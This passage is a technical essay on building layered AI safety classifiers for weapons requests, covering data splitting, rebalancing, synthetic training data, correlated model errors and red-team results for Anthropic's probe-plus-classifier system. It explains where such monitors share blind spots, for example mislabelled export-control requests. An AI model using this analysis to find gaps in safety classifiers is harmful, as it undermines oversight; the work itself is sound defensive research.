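Performance fell most on the hardest task. When the researchers trained on only a portion of the data, the split version did much worse than ordinary BERT. They suspect that it overfitted to individual slices, because SISA training goes over the early slices many times. Safeguard layers don't need slices, so a developer could avoid that part of the drop. Still, the method did poorly with small training sets, and a set of rare positives is small by definition.

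Splitting the data much further doesn't always lower average accuracy by much. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports SISA results with up to 200 shards on three data sets.

| Data set | 5 shards | 50 shards | 200 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.7% | 79.8% | 78.6% |
| Adult (people's incomes) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Covertype (types of forest) | 72.0% | 71.5% | 70.6% |

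Going from five shards to 200 left each classifier with one-fortieth of the data, but accuracy fell by only one to two points. The models retrained in under four seconds, so they must have been very small compared with a fine-tuned safety classifier. Accuracy could also have fallen more on smaller classes than on average. About a quarter of the people in the Adult data are high earners. If all the extra mistakes were about them, recall on high earners would have fallen by nearly six points, and by more if the classifier had improved on everyone else.

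Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023), in *FairSISA*, tested the method on a task closer to a safety classifier's. They fine-tuned three small language models, BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2, to recognise toxic posts in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They used one, three, five or seven shards and averaged the results over five random starts. With seven shards, each shard held fewer than 3,000 posts. Accuracy generally fell for all three models as the number of shards grew.

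The researchers also compared the models' recall and false-positive rates on posts that mentioned religion and posts that didn't, and did the same for race. Splitting had no consistent effect on these gaps, which varied widely with the number of shards. For BERT, three shards consistently produced a larger gap for religion than a single model did. For DistilGPT2, splitting widened the gap for race. A fall in average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how splitting affects a particular group of posts.

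This study doesn't measure tail recall, though. The gap combines recall with false alarms, and Kadhe and colleagues used broad groups, such as any mention of religion, partly because most narrower groups made up much less of the data. In another test, they gave one shard equal numbers of toxic and harmless posts from both groups and spread the rest randomly over the other shards. Without any correction, the gaps were much larger than with an ordinary random split. Assigning weapons requests by source could have a similar effect, since it can give each layer a lopsided mix.

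The same paper cites Koch and Soll's 2023 study of SISA on imbalanced data sets. According to the study's subtitle, unlearning with SISA "comes at the expense of minority classes". A safeguard developer should expect this pattern if each shard has too few examples of a class.

The findings were less worrying in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which used SISA to train small neural networks on the Adult data, on bank customers and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Before any deletions, SISA didn't necessarily make the results less fair. One of the four fairness measures was the difference in recall between two groups, such as men and women.

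But they left out two data sets with fewer than 1,000 records, because unlearning methods are designed for large ones. Their results therefore don't cover the small samples where splitting should do the most damage. The groups they compared were also large, so each shard would still have had many examples from both.

### From digits and photographs to weapons requests

Weapons requests vary in subject, wording and disguise, so a layer may need more examples of them than of handwritten 8s, which look much alike. On MNIST, 50 images of the digit 8 were enough for the best result. In the running example, two layers would have 200 weapons examples each and four would have 100, which looks fairly safe compared with the experiments in which a rare class disappeared. But if a layer's 100 examples cover 25 sub-types, it has an average of four for each. In their variety, weapons requests are more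 like the ImageNet photographs, where 64 examples per class were too few for good performance without prior training.

Thousands of ordinary harmful requests could help a layer detect the rare category, because it may learn general signs of bad intent from them, such as attempts to avoid the police. But those signs won't help with a weapons request that looks like legitimate research, and such requests are probably among the hardest to detect.

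Prior training reduced the loss substantially in one of the image experiments. Bourtoule and colleagues started with a model trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They split the training data into ten shards, which left each classifier about 50 photographs per class. Accuracy was only about four points lower than without splitting, and top-5 accuracy was less than one point lower. This loss was far smaller than in the ImageNet experiment, even though each classifier had slightly fewer examples per class, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

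A language model's existing knowledge of chemistry and biology could help a safety classifier in the same way. That would fit Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers lost less recall on unfamiliar attacks. The smaller drop in top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100 also suggests that the loss is limited, since the correct class was usually still among the five best guesses, though it came first less often. A safety classifier could similarly give a weapons request a fairly high score that still falls short of a strict threshold.

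A developer could estimate the loss in detection before splitting its examples. It would set aside some real weapons requests for testing, then train the same classifier on all the remaining ones, on random halves and on random quarters, drawing several of each. The ordinary harmful and harmless examples would stay the same throughout. After each run, the developer would reset the threshold to the same false-positive rate on harmless traffic and measure recall on the test requests. If recall was nearly as high with half the examples as with all of them, two layers could split them with little loss of recall. A steep fall would mean the examples were too scarce to divide.

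The draws should also divide the examples the way the developer plans to. Random halves usually contain something from every common sub-type, so they would underestimate the loss from a split by source, which can remove a whole sub-type. The developer could leave out one attacker's requests at a time and measure recall on them, which would show how well a layer detects a trick that appears only in the other layer's training examples.

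## Whether rebalancing can make up for missing examples

If a developer's layers miss too many weapons requests after a split, the developer may try to make the remaining examples count for more. The standard methods for this are called rebalancing, and most of them change the ratio of positives to negatives. The split kept that ratio at one in 250 but took 200 distinct weapons requests from each layer, and reweighting the remaining 200 doesn't replace the missing ones.

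A lopsided ratio of positives to negatives can still cause its own problems, which rebalancing can fix. For example, if a layer again only has to distinguish weapons requests from everything else, its half contains 200 positive examples and 49,800 negative ones.

### What each remedy changes

Moving the threshold doesn't change the trained classifier. When positives are this rare, few requests score above the default threshold of 0.5, so a classifier that uses it flags almost nothing. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain how to choose a better threshold. For example, 0.1 suits someone who would accept up to nine false alarms for each true case. Developers who derive the threshold from a false-positive rate have already made this adjustment. Moving the threshold can't help with a weapons request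 that scores below thousands of harmless ones, because any threshold low enough to catch it would flag them too.

Class weights multiply each positive's term in the training loss by *w*. If requests of a certain kind are dangerous with probability *q*, the average loss for a score *p* becomes −*wq* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*). The predicted odds of danger are then *w* times too high. With a weight of 10, a request with a 2% chance of being dangerous scores about 17%. Every request's odds rise by the same factor, so setting the threshold by false-positive rate cancels the effect, as it does for the copy design's intercept. The cancellation is exact only if the classifier can learn the true probabilities. A simpler classifier has to trade mistakes on some requests against mistakes on others, and the weights can make that tradeoff better or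 worse.

Logit adjustment corrects each class's score for how common the class is. If one example in 250 is positive, applying the adjustment after training adds about 5.5 to every request's log-odds (also called the logit). Flagging requests with an adjusted probability above 50% is then the same as flagging those above 0.4% before the adjustment, so with two classes it is another way of moving the threshold.

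Repeating positives has the same average effect as weighting them. If the developer enters each weapons example ten times, positives rise from 0.4% to 3.9% of the half. Repetition can help neural networks, which learn from small batches of examples. About 77% of random batches of 64 contain no weapons example before the repetition, compared with about 8% afterwards. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Self-paced Ensemble for Highly Imbalanced Massive Data Classification* that neural networks get stuck in poor solutions because so few batches contain a positive.

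But repeating examples ten times adds no new kind of request. In the earlier case of 50 sub-types with two requests each, a random split leaves a layer with no examples of about 12 sub-types, and repetition cannot supply them. The layer has one example of about 25 others, so it trains on ten copies of one text for each and may learn to recognise little more than that text's wording. Weiss warns of this kind of overfitting and notes that over-sampling "introduces no new data".

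Another way to rebalance is to discard negatives. According to Wang's results, this has little downside while negatives still far outnumber positives. But discarding them until the classes are equal would remove 49,600 requests, probably including most of the harmless ones that closely resemble weapons requests.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new positives from existing ones. It picks a positive *x* and one of its five nearest positive neighbours *x′*, then places a new point on the line between them at *x* + λ(*x′* − *x*), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Sentences can't be averaged this way, so a developer would apply SMOTE to numbers such as the activations that a probe reads. If a layer has only one example of a sub-type, all of that example's neighbours come from other sub-types, and a point halfway between them may match no request that anyone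 would send. In medical data, according to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), SMOTE can produce unrealistic combinations of laboratory values. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that with large samples SMOTE tends to copy the original points.

Focal loss shrinks the loss terms of examples that the classifier already gets right. A common version multiplies each term by the square of the gap between score and label. Suppose 49,000 harmless requests score 0.01 and the 200 weapons requests score 0.1. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the harmless requests contribute about 490 to the total loss and the weapons requests about 460. Under focal loss, they contribute about 0.05 and 373, so training concentrates on the weapons requests. It also concentrates on mislabelled examples, because a classifier that judges one correctly disagrees with its label.

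| Remedy within one half | Positives in training | Different real positives | Negatives in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or logit adjustment after training | 200 | 200 | 49,800 |
| Class weight of 10 | 200, each counting ten times | 200 | 49,800 |
| Tenfold repetition | 2,000 | 200 | 49,800 |
| Discarding down to equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| SMOTE, to ten times the number | 2,000, of which 1,800 interpolated | 200 | 49,800 |
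| Focal loss | 200 | 200 | 49,800, with easy ones almost ignored |

### A limit set by the minority examples

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves a limit on what any such method can achieve. In its basic setting, each example is a single number between 0 and 1, and the training data contain many examples of one class and few of the other. The test counts both classes equally. The paper assumes little about the data except that each class's density changes gradually between 0 and 1.

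A method's excess risk is how much more often it errs than a classifier that knows the true distributions. The minimax excess risk is the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee on the hardest problem. Chatterji and his co-authors show that it is at least 1/(600·*n*^(1/3)), where *n* is the number of minority examples, so adding majority examples doesn't lower this bound. A developer with unlimited harmless requests would know exactly how common each kind of request is among them, but would still need examples of weapons requests to tell whether a given kind is more common there.

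They then show that a simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It discards majority examples at random until the classes are equal, divides the range from 0 to 1 into a number of intervals proportional to *n*^(1/3), and labels each interval with the class that has more examples in it. So in the worst case, no method, including weighting and SMOTE, can improve on discarding by more than a constant factor.

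By this formula, going from 400 positives to 200 raises the limit by 26%, and going to 100 raises it by 59%. The limit is only about 0.03 percentage points for 200 examples, so its growth is more informative than its size. Despite the theorem, a safeguard developer still has reason to keep extra harmless data, because a layer that may flag only 0.1% of harmless requests has to handle the most suspicious-looking one in a thousand, and 200 harmless examples are unlikely to include it.

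One of the paper's two exceptions covers groups that differ in subject but share the same rule for what counts as harmful. The limit then depends on *n*(2 − τ) + *m*τ, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of minority and majority examples and τ is the overlap between the groups' subjects, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With 200 conversations on weapons-related subjects and 49,800 on others, that sum is 400 at zero overlap and 5,360 at an overlap of 0.1, which more than halves the limit. According to the paper, real data sets probably don't overlap enough for this to help.

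The other exception is a method that uses known structure in the data. A pretrained language model's knowledge of chemistry and biology may count as such structure, which would make the worst case too pessimistic for safety classifiers.

Discarding majority examples has had mixed results on published benchmarks. Chatterji and colleagues compare it with the best reported method on six of them. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, discarding reached 71.8% accuracy on the worst-performing group, against 72.0% for the best method. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it reached 68.9% against 78.0%, so the discarded examples clearly carried useful information there.

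They also ran an experiment with photographs of 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, using four-fifths for training and the rest for validation. They trained neural networks with losses that gave dogs more weight, then added dogs, cats, or both in the original five-to-one ratio. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about six percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both was less than two points better than adding only dogs. Since adding both kept the ratio constant, the gain must have come mainly from the number of dogs. The experiment started with hundreds of dogs and a mild imbalance, so the size of the gain may not carry over to weapons requests.

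### SMOTE against a tuned threshold

Many published experiments report that SMOTE helps. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies that each proposed a method for imbalanced data, and 68 reported their own method as the best. The choice of classifier and threshold for comparison explains much of the disagreement in this research.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested seven classifiers on 73 data sets. They compared SMOTE and its variants with plain repetition and with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. The table gives average F1 scores for four of the classifiers. XGBoost and CatBoost, the two strongest, combine many decision trees.

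| Classifier | No rebalancing, threshold 0.5 | No rebalancing, tuned threshold | Positives repeated, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Single decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.529 |

For the two strongest classifiers, tuning the threshold and repetition each did as well as SMOTE. SMOTE also didn't improve CatBoost's ranking of positives above negatives. Its AUC, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, was 0.889 without SMOTE and 0.887 with it. The small neural network's AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.804, so for weak classifiers rebalancing did more than shift the scores. Elor and Averbuch-Elor therefore recommend rebalancing where developers can't use a strong classifier or can't adjust the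 threshold.

A large gain in recall at a fixed threshold can be misleading. According to *Evaluating resampling methods on a real-life highly imbalanced online credit card payments* (2022), SMOTE raised CatBoost's recall on real card payments by 623% but cut its precision by 92%. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell by 64%.

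Intharah and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests. SMOTE did better than no rebalancing in 83.5% of comparisons on a threshold-dependent measure, but in only 34.3% on PR-AUC. They also caution against applying the favourable results to data with many features. Of the catalogued data sets with a stated size, half had nine features or fewer, whereas a probe may take thousands of activations as input.

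### Scores that overstate the danger

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 are dangerous. The class-weight formula shows why rebalancing spoils this, and van den Goorbergh's team measured the damage for logistic regression. They trained it to recognise malignant ovarian tumours using data from 2,695 patients, 518 of whom had malignant tumours. Without rebalancing, and with a threshold of 0.5, it caught 29% to 31% of malignant tumours. They then tried repetition, discarding and SMOTE, and also tried lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, without rebalancing. All four approaches raised recall to between 69% and 75%, with a similar increase in false alarms.

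The AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, but the rebalanced models' probabilities were far too high. After SMOTE, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 21%. The team also simulated 24 settings, some with only about 25 positives in the training data, and found no evidence that rebalancing systematically improved the AUC. This study is probably the most relevant of these to a linear probe, although the simulated models had at most 24 inputs.

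Inflated scores need not be a problem for a layer that compares its own score with its own threshold. In Anthropic's system, however, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score and the classifier's. Retraining either one on repeated positives would inflate its scores and distort the sum, unless the developer recalibrated those scores or chose new weights.

The damage may be smaller with other classifiers. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that with ensembles of decision trees on five data sets, SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies by only 0.009. Discarding negatives was much worse on a data set with 70 negatives per positive, where the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Recalibrating the scores after training removed the damage and left the ranking almost unchanged. But a study that Intharah and colleagues cite found that recalibration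 couldn't always repair the damage. A safeguard developer would also need real weapons examples to recalibrate with.

### Evidence that rebalancing can help

The best evidence in favour of rebalancing comes from methods that choose negatives carefully. Self-paced ensembles, which Liu and colleagues introduced, train several classifiers in turn:

1. The first classifier trains on all the positives and an equal number of random negatives.
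2. The program measures how badly the classifiers so far misjudge each negative, and sorts the negatives into 20 groups from easy to hard.
3. It draws a new set of negatives, as many as there are positives. In early rounds each group contributes about the same total error, so the set contains few hard cases. Later rounds move towards equal numbers from every group, which brings in more of them.
4. The next classifier trains on all the positives and this new set. After ten classifiers, the program averages their scores.

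The team tested this on credit-card data with about 316 frauds among 170,885 training transactions, close to a layer's 200 weapons requests among 50,000. The table gives PR-AUC, where higher is better.

| Treatment | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.803 |
| Surplus negatives discarded at random | 0.022 | 0.511 |
| Frauds repeated until the classes were equal | 0.052 | 0.706 |
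| SMOTE until the classes were equal | 0.046 | 0.672 |
| Self-paced ensemble of ten | 0.755 | 0.849 |

The self-paced ensemble performed better than no treatment without any new fraud cases, so careful use of the negatives can recover some performance. Averaging ten classifiers probably helped too. The other three treatments seriously harmed performance, including logistic regression's ranking, which contradicts the simple theory that weighting only shifts every score. Making the classes equal meant repeating each fraud about 540 times, and a simple model can fit the resulting data badly. The team didn't vary the number of frauds, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gain would offset losing half of them.

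Other evidence supports rebalancing. Intharah's team describes a 2019 benchmark of 104 data sets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four classifiers tested, in one case from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles or tuned thresholds. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* reports that training without rebalancing was competitive on most data sets, but that rebalancing improved results on extremely imbalanced ones. Weapons requests, with one positive in 250, may be imbalanced enough to benefit.

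Recent results suggest that pretrained models do better without rebalancing. Intharah and colleagues tested TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained to classify tables of data, on 38 tasks. Adding SMOTE's synthetic examples lowered its PR-AUC by a median of 0.032 and its AUC by 0.017. They also cite a preprint on an earlier version, in which moving the threshold worked better on two-class tasks than repeating, discarding or synthesising examples. As a compromise, researchers have trained deep networks on the natural mix of examples and then retrained only the final classifier on balanced samples. A safeguard developer could similarly balance the data for a probe and leave the language model beneath it unchanged. None of these tests involved a fine-tuned safety classifier, so the evidence is indirect.

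### Keeping the two halves apart

If the developer divides the data first, all these remedies can run inside one half, and neither layer learns anything from the other's weapons requests. If the developer instead repeated every weapons request ten times and then assigned the copies at random, both layers would receive at least one copy of a given request 99.8% of the time, effectively turning the full split into the copy design. Running SMOTE on the common pool has a similar effect, because a synthetic point between a request in one half and a neighbour in the other carries information about both.

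Researchers often make the mistake of resampling their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Intharah and colleagues read in full 110 studies that applied existing resampling methods and found this mistake in 46. In research on predicting premature births, more than 20 studies reported near-perfect results that fell sharply when other researchers split the data first.

Tuning can also give the layers the same weaknesses. Elor and Averbuch-Elor set aside a fifth of each data set to choose thresholds and settings. If two layers share a validation set, both will favour settings that suit the same weapons requests, and both may neglect a sub-type that the set lacks. Choosing a single threshold can carry only a little information from one layer's data to the other, but choosing the best of many configurations can carry much more. The search for one SMOTE variant covered 294 configurations.

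Cross-validation inside each half avoids this. In the ovarian study, the researchers divided the training data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. A layer could choose its settings this way and then train on all 200 of its weapons requests. Setting the threshold for a given false-positive rate requires only harmless traffic, so both layers can use the same sample for it without sharing any weapons examples.

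## Whether synthetic examples bring a shared source back

With synthetic fill, each layer has different real weapons requests, but the generated ones usually all come from the same process. With two layers, each has 200 real requests and receives 200 generated ones. If the same policy text, language model and filter produced both batches, half of each layer's positives have a common origin, and with four layers the share rises to three-quarters.

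### Six steps that two layers can share

A typical pipeline starts from a written policy and a few real examples, called seeds. In *Fence*, for instance, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built small classifiers for two applications at JPMorgan Chase by giving a generator model some harmless user queries and a definition of what the classifier should catch. Templates can then turn each generated request into many variants, a second model can label them, and a filter can discard the ones that look wrong. Any of these steps can give two layers a shared source again.

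| Shared step | Requests that both layers then tend to miss |
|---|---|
| Real positives used as seeds | Requests unlike any that the developer has collected |
| Written policy | Sub-types that the policy omits or lists as harmless |
| Generator model | Requests built on ideas or phrasing that this model rarely produces |
| Labelling model | Dangerous requests that this model takes for harmless ones, for example because the writer claims a profession |
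| Augmentation templates | Disguises and languages missing from the list of templates |
| Quality filter | Odd or ambiguous requests that the filter discards as unrealistic |

Dividing the real examples between the layers separates only the seeds used to generate synthetic ones, and only if the developer seeds each layer's generator from that layer's own share. Otherwise, paraphrases of one layer's real requests end up in the other layer's training data, which is effectively the copy design.

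Patterns in a generator's output can affect classifiers from different developers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) linked a weakness in several families of safety classifier to the way developers generate training answers. They found much less of this weakness in two classifiers whose training data was built differently.

In the SingGuard-NSFA pipeline, one larger model can reject any example from the 74 generators. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled requests that the larger model misjudges. Classifiers trained on the filtered data never learn from those requests, however many generators are used.

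### A policy that leaves something out

Suppose two layers each have 200 real weapons requests, with no overlap, and a generator produces another 200 for each from the same policy. The policy covers making, obtaining and using weapons but omits evading export controls. If 5% of real weapons requests ask for help with that, each layer has about ten real examples of it, and the generator adds none.

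The damage depends on whether those ten real examples keep their labels. If they do, each layer learns as much from them as it would have without the generated examples. But a developer that has a model check the generated labels may well run the real examples through the same check. A model that follows the policy could mark a question about export paperwork as harmless, and each layer would then learn that such questions are safe.

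The table uses invented rates. Without the fill, each layer catches 60% of export-control requests and 75% of other weapons requests. The fill raises the rate for other weapons requests to 85%. The two layers' misses are independent within each group.

| Design | Each layer's recall on export-control requests | Export-control requests that both miss | All weapons requests that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
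| No fill | 60% and 60% | 16% | 6.7% |
| One policy, real examples keep their labels | 60% and 60% | 16% | 2.9% |
| One policy, and a model relabels the real examples by it | 30% and 30% | 49% | 4.6% |
| Two policies, of which one has the omission and the relabelling | 30% and 85% | 10.5% | 2.7% |

With one policy and relabelling, the overall joint miss rate is still lower than without the fill (4.6% against 6.7%), but three times as many export-control requests get through. The 49% figure for those requests is probably too low, because layers that learned the same wrong rule will tend to miss the same requests. If they missed exactly the same ones, 70% would get past both.

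A test set generated from the same policy wouldn't reveal any of this, because it would contain no export-control requests. The measured joint miss rate would be about 2%. The developer could instead test each layer on the other's real requests, but this would work only if nobody had changed the labels to match the policy.

### Different models, similar requests

A developer could give each layer its own generator, but this helps only if the generators write different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

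Answers from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models once produced an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that using several models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 of randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs answer different prompts, so they aren't a matched baseline, as Jiang and colleagues note. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for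 much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

For training data, the number of different ideas matters more than the similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Jiang's team collected 2,150 answers from 43 other models, and 90.2% of them made the same comparison. Yet those answers contained 144 different comparisons, nearly all of them rare. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, so answers on other topics may vary more.

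If two generators treat weapons requests the same way, both will mostly write the same obvious requests and occasionally something unusual. Suppose each writes a certain unusual kind of request once in a thousand. A batch of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, and two separate batches have a 55% chance of both containing none. With batches of 3,000, the chance that both contain none falls to about 0.2%. Generating far more requests than the developer needs and keeping a varied selection could therefore recover rare ideas, though not ideas that neither model ever produces.

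Changing the instructions seems to vary the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The poet version more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread. Among the answers that a model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas little weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be chance. Giving each layer's generator a different prompt takes almost no effort, but it probably adds little new subject matter.

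Neither team has a matched set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and hired attackers who work through the same eight questions may also write similar requests. Generated requests may therefore not be less varied than the real ones a developer can collect.

A detailed policy also limits the generator's influence. In the SingGuard-NSFA project, every model used the same list of 185 variants, so coverage depended on that list rather than on what each model would produce unprompted.

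### Different models, similar mistakes

Switching to a different model for labelling or filtering may also bring less independence than a developer would hope, because different models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

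On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed somewhat more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

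These figures don't transfer directly to safety labels. A labeller that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" has only one way to be wrong, so two mistaken labellers always agree. The developer needs to know how often they are wrong about the same request. Error consistency, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on, captures this. It is

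*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong.

Suppose two labellers each label 90% of the weapons requests correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, *k* is 0.5, and both mislabel 5.5% of the requests, compared with 1% under independence. Goel and colleagues extend *k* to use the models' probabilities, and report that leading models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. A developer that uses the best available labeller for every layer may therefore be making the layers' mistakes more alike.

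Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, a job close to that of a quality filter. Nine judge models graded other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, and this correlation was weaker but still present after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the effect to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

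A filter similar to the generator will probably accept the generator's typical mistakes and reject requests that neither model would have written. Exam questions have agreed answers, but a weapons label depends on a policy. A clear policy might therefore make labellers' errors less correlated than these figures suggest, or more correlated if the policy is wrong.

### Learning to recognise generated text

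If all the generated examples are dangerous and all the harmless examples are real, a classifier can lower its training loss by learning to recognize generated text. Real attackers' requests mostly don't look generated, so the classifier would score them as less dangerous. Two layers could both learn this shortcut, even with separate policies, generators and data, and then miss the same real requests.

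*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) proposes a way to detect whether a classifier was trained on generated text. The method is based on a similar hypothesis, that such a classifier will be more confident about generated text and less confident about real text than one trained on real data.

The closest evidence comes from classifiers that recognise the source of a text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, trained linear probes on 18 data sets of malicious and harmless prompts. Six of the sets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so for those 11, recognising the set was enough to know the label. When the test prompts came from the same sets as the training prompts, the probe on one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole set at a time for testing, the AUC was 0.912. A separate classifier correctly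 identified a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time.

Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, the remedies from the previous section, didn't close the gap. A 12.5-point gap in accuracy appeared even on data sets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so single-label sources can't be the whole explanation. The sets also differed in subject and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of generated text.

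*Fence* comes closer, because all the unsafe queries in its training data were generated and all the safe ones were real. Lakara and colleagues paired the generator with a second model, the discriminator, which is given one real and one generated query and has to identify which is which. They used its explanations to improve the generator's instructions, so that the next batch would look more real. When they let the program revise the discriminator's instructions too, the discriminator began to separate safe text from harmful text instead of real text from generated text. The two distinctions coincide in that data, so the researchers kept the discriminator's instructions fixed.

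They tested the finished classifiers only on real, human-labelled queries, which is the right way to check whether a classifier has taken the shortcut of recognising generated text. One classifier looked for prompt injection, meaning attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions. It was right on 95% of 581 queries, 114 of them unsafe. Even if all of its roughly 29 mistakes were missed unsafe queries, it caught about 85 of the 114. A classifier that relied only on the shortcut would have caught few of them.

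The other classifier looked for off-topic questions and did much worse. It was right on 76% of 200 queries, while flagging nothing would have been right on 77%. The published scores imply that it caught slightly under half of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. Either the shortcut or a blurred boundary between topics could explain this, and the paper doesn't test which.

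Data from the full procedure gave both classifiers a higher average F1 score over the two classes than data from a single pass of the generator: 0.92 instead of 0.86 for prompt injection, and 0.66 instead of 0.45 for off-topic questions. This suggests that making generated text harder to tell from real text helps on real queries. The unsafe queries here were injections and off-topic questions to a bank's software, which are easier for a model to imitate than a weapons request from a trained scientist.

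The obvious remedy is to generate harmless examples as well, as Anthropic and the SingGuard-NSFA team do, but a small number won't remove the problem. Suppose a layer has 200 real and 200 generated weapons requests, and 49,800 real harmless ones. If the developer adds 200 generated harmless requests, half of all generated texts are dangerous, against 0.4% of real ones, so looking generated is still a strong clue that a request is dangerous. To remove that clue, generated text would have to make up the same share of both classes. The developer would need another 49,600 generated harmless requests, or would have to discard most of the real harmless ones and lose the variety of ordinary traffic.

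A small matched set still helps, because the layer must use features other than style to separate the generated texts from one another. The developer can measure any remaining reliance on style by comparing recall on real weapons requests with recall on generated ones at the same threshold.

### A probe and a classifier trained on the same examples

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best evidence that layers can share a data source and still make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges used for the text classifiers, so both were built from the same policy and generation pipeline. Only the labels differed, because the text classifiers learned from the pipeline's yes-or-no labels and the probe learned from probabilities produced by another classifier. The researchers found that yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

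The inputs differed much more. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. Its scores were less correlated with the larger text classifier's than the smaller text classifier's were, and it made the better partner. Giving the probe and the larger text classifier equal weight was close to the best choice. Anthropic says the probe and the text classifier each pick up things the other can't.

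The test was fair in that its 7,000 exchanges came from attackers whose work had never gone into training, so none of the classifiers could have memorised their tricks.

Some details weaken the result. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges that they used to score it, which inflates every pair's measured performance. About 1.4% of the attempts, or roughly 100 exchanges, succeeded against the best probe, so the comparisons rest on few successes. The correlation is between scores, and two classifiers can rank requests differently overall but still miss the same few.

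Results from the complete systems are weaker evidence than the headline rates suggest. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe (0.005 per thousand) and five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade of two text classifiers (0.009 per thousand). At the cascade's rate, attackers would be expected to find fewer than two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could easily be luck. The reduction in computation was clearer, since the system with the probe needed about an eighth as much as the cascade.

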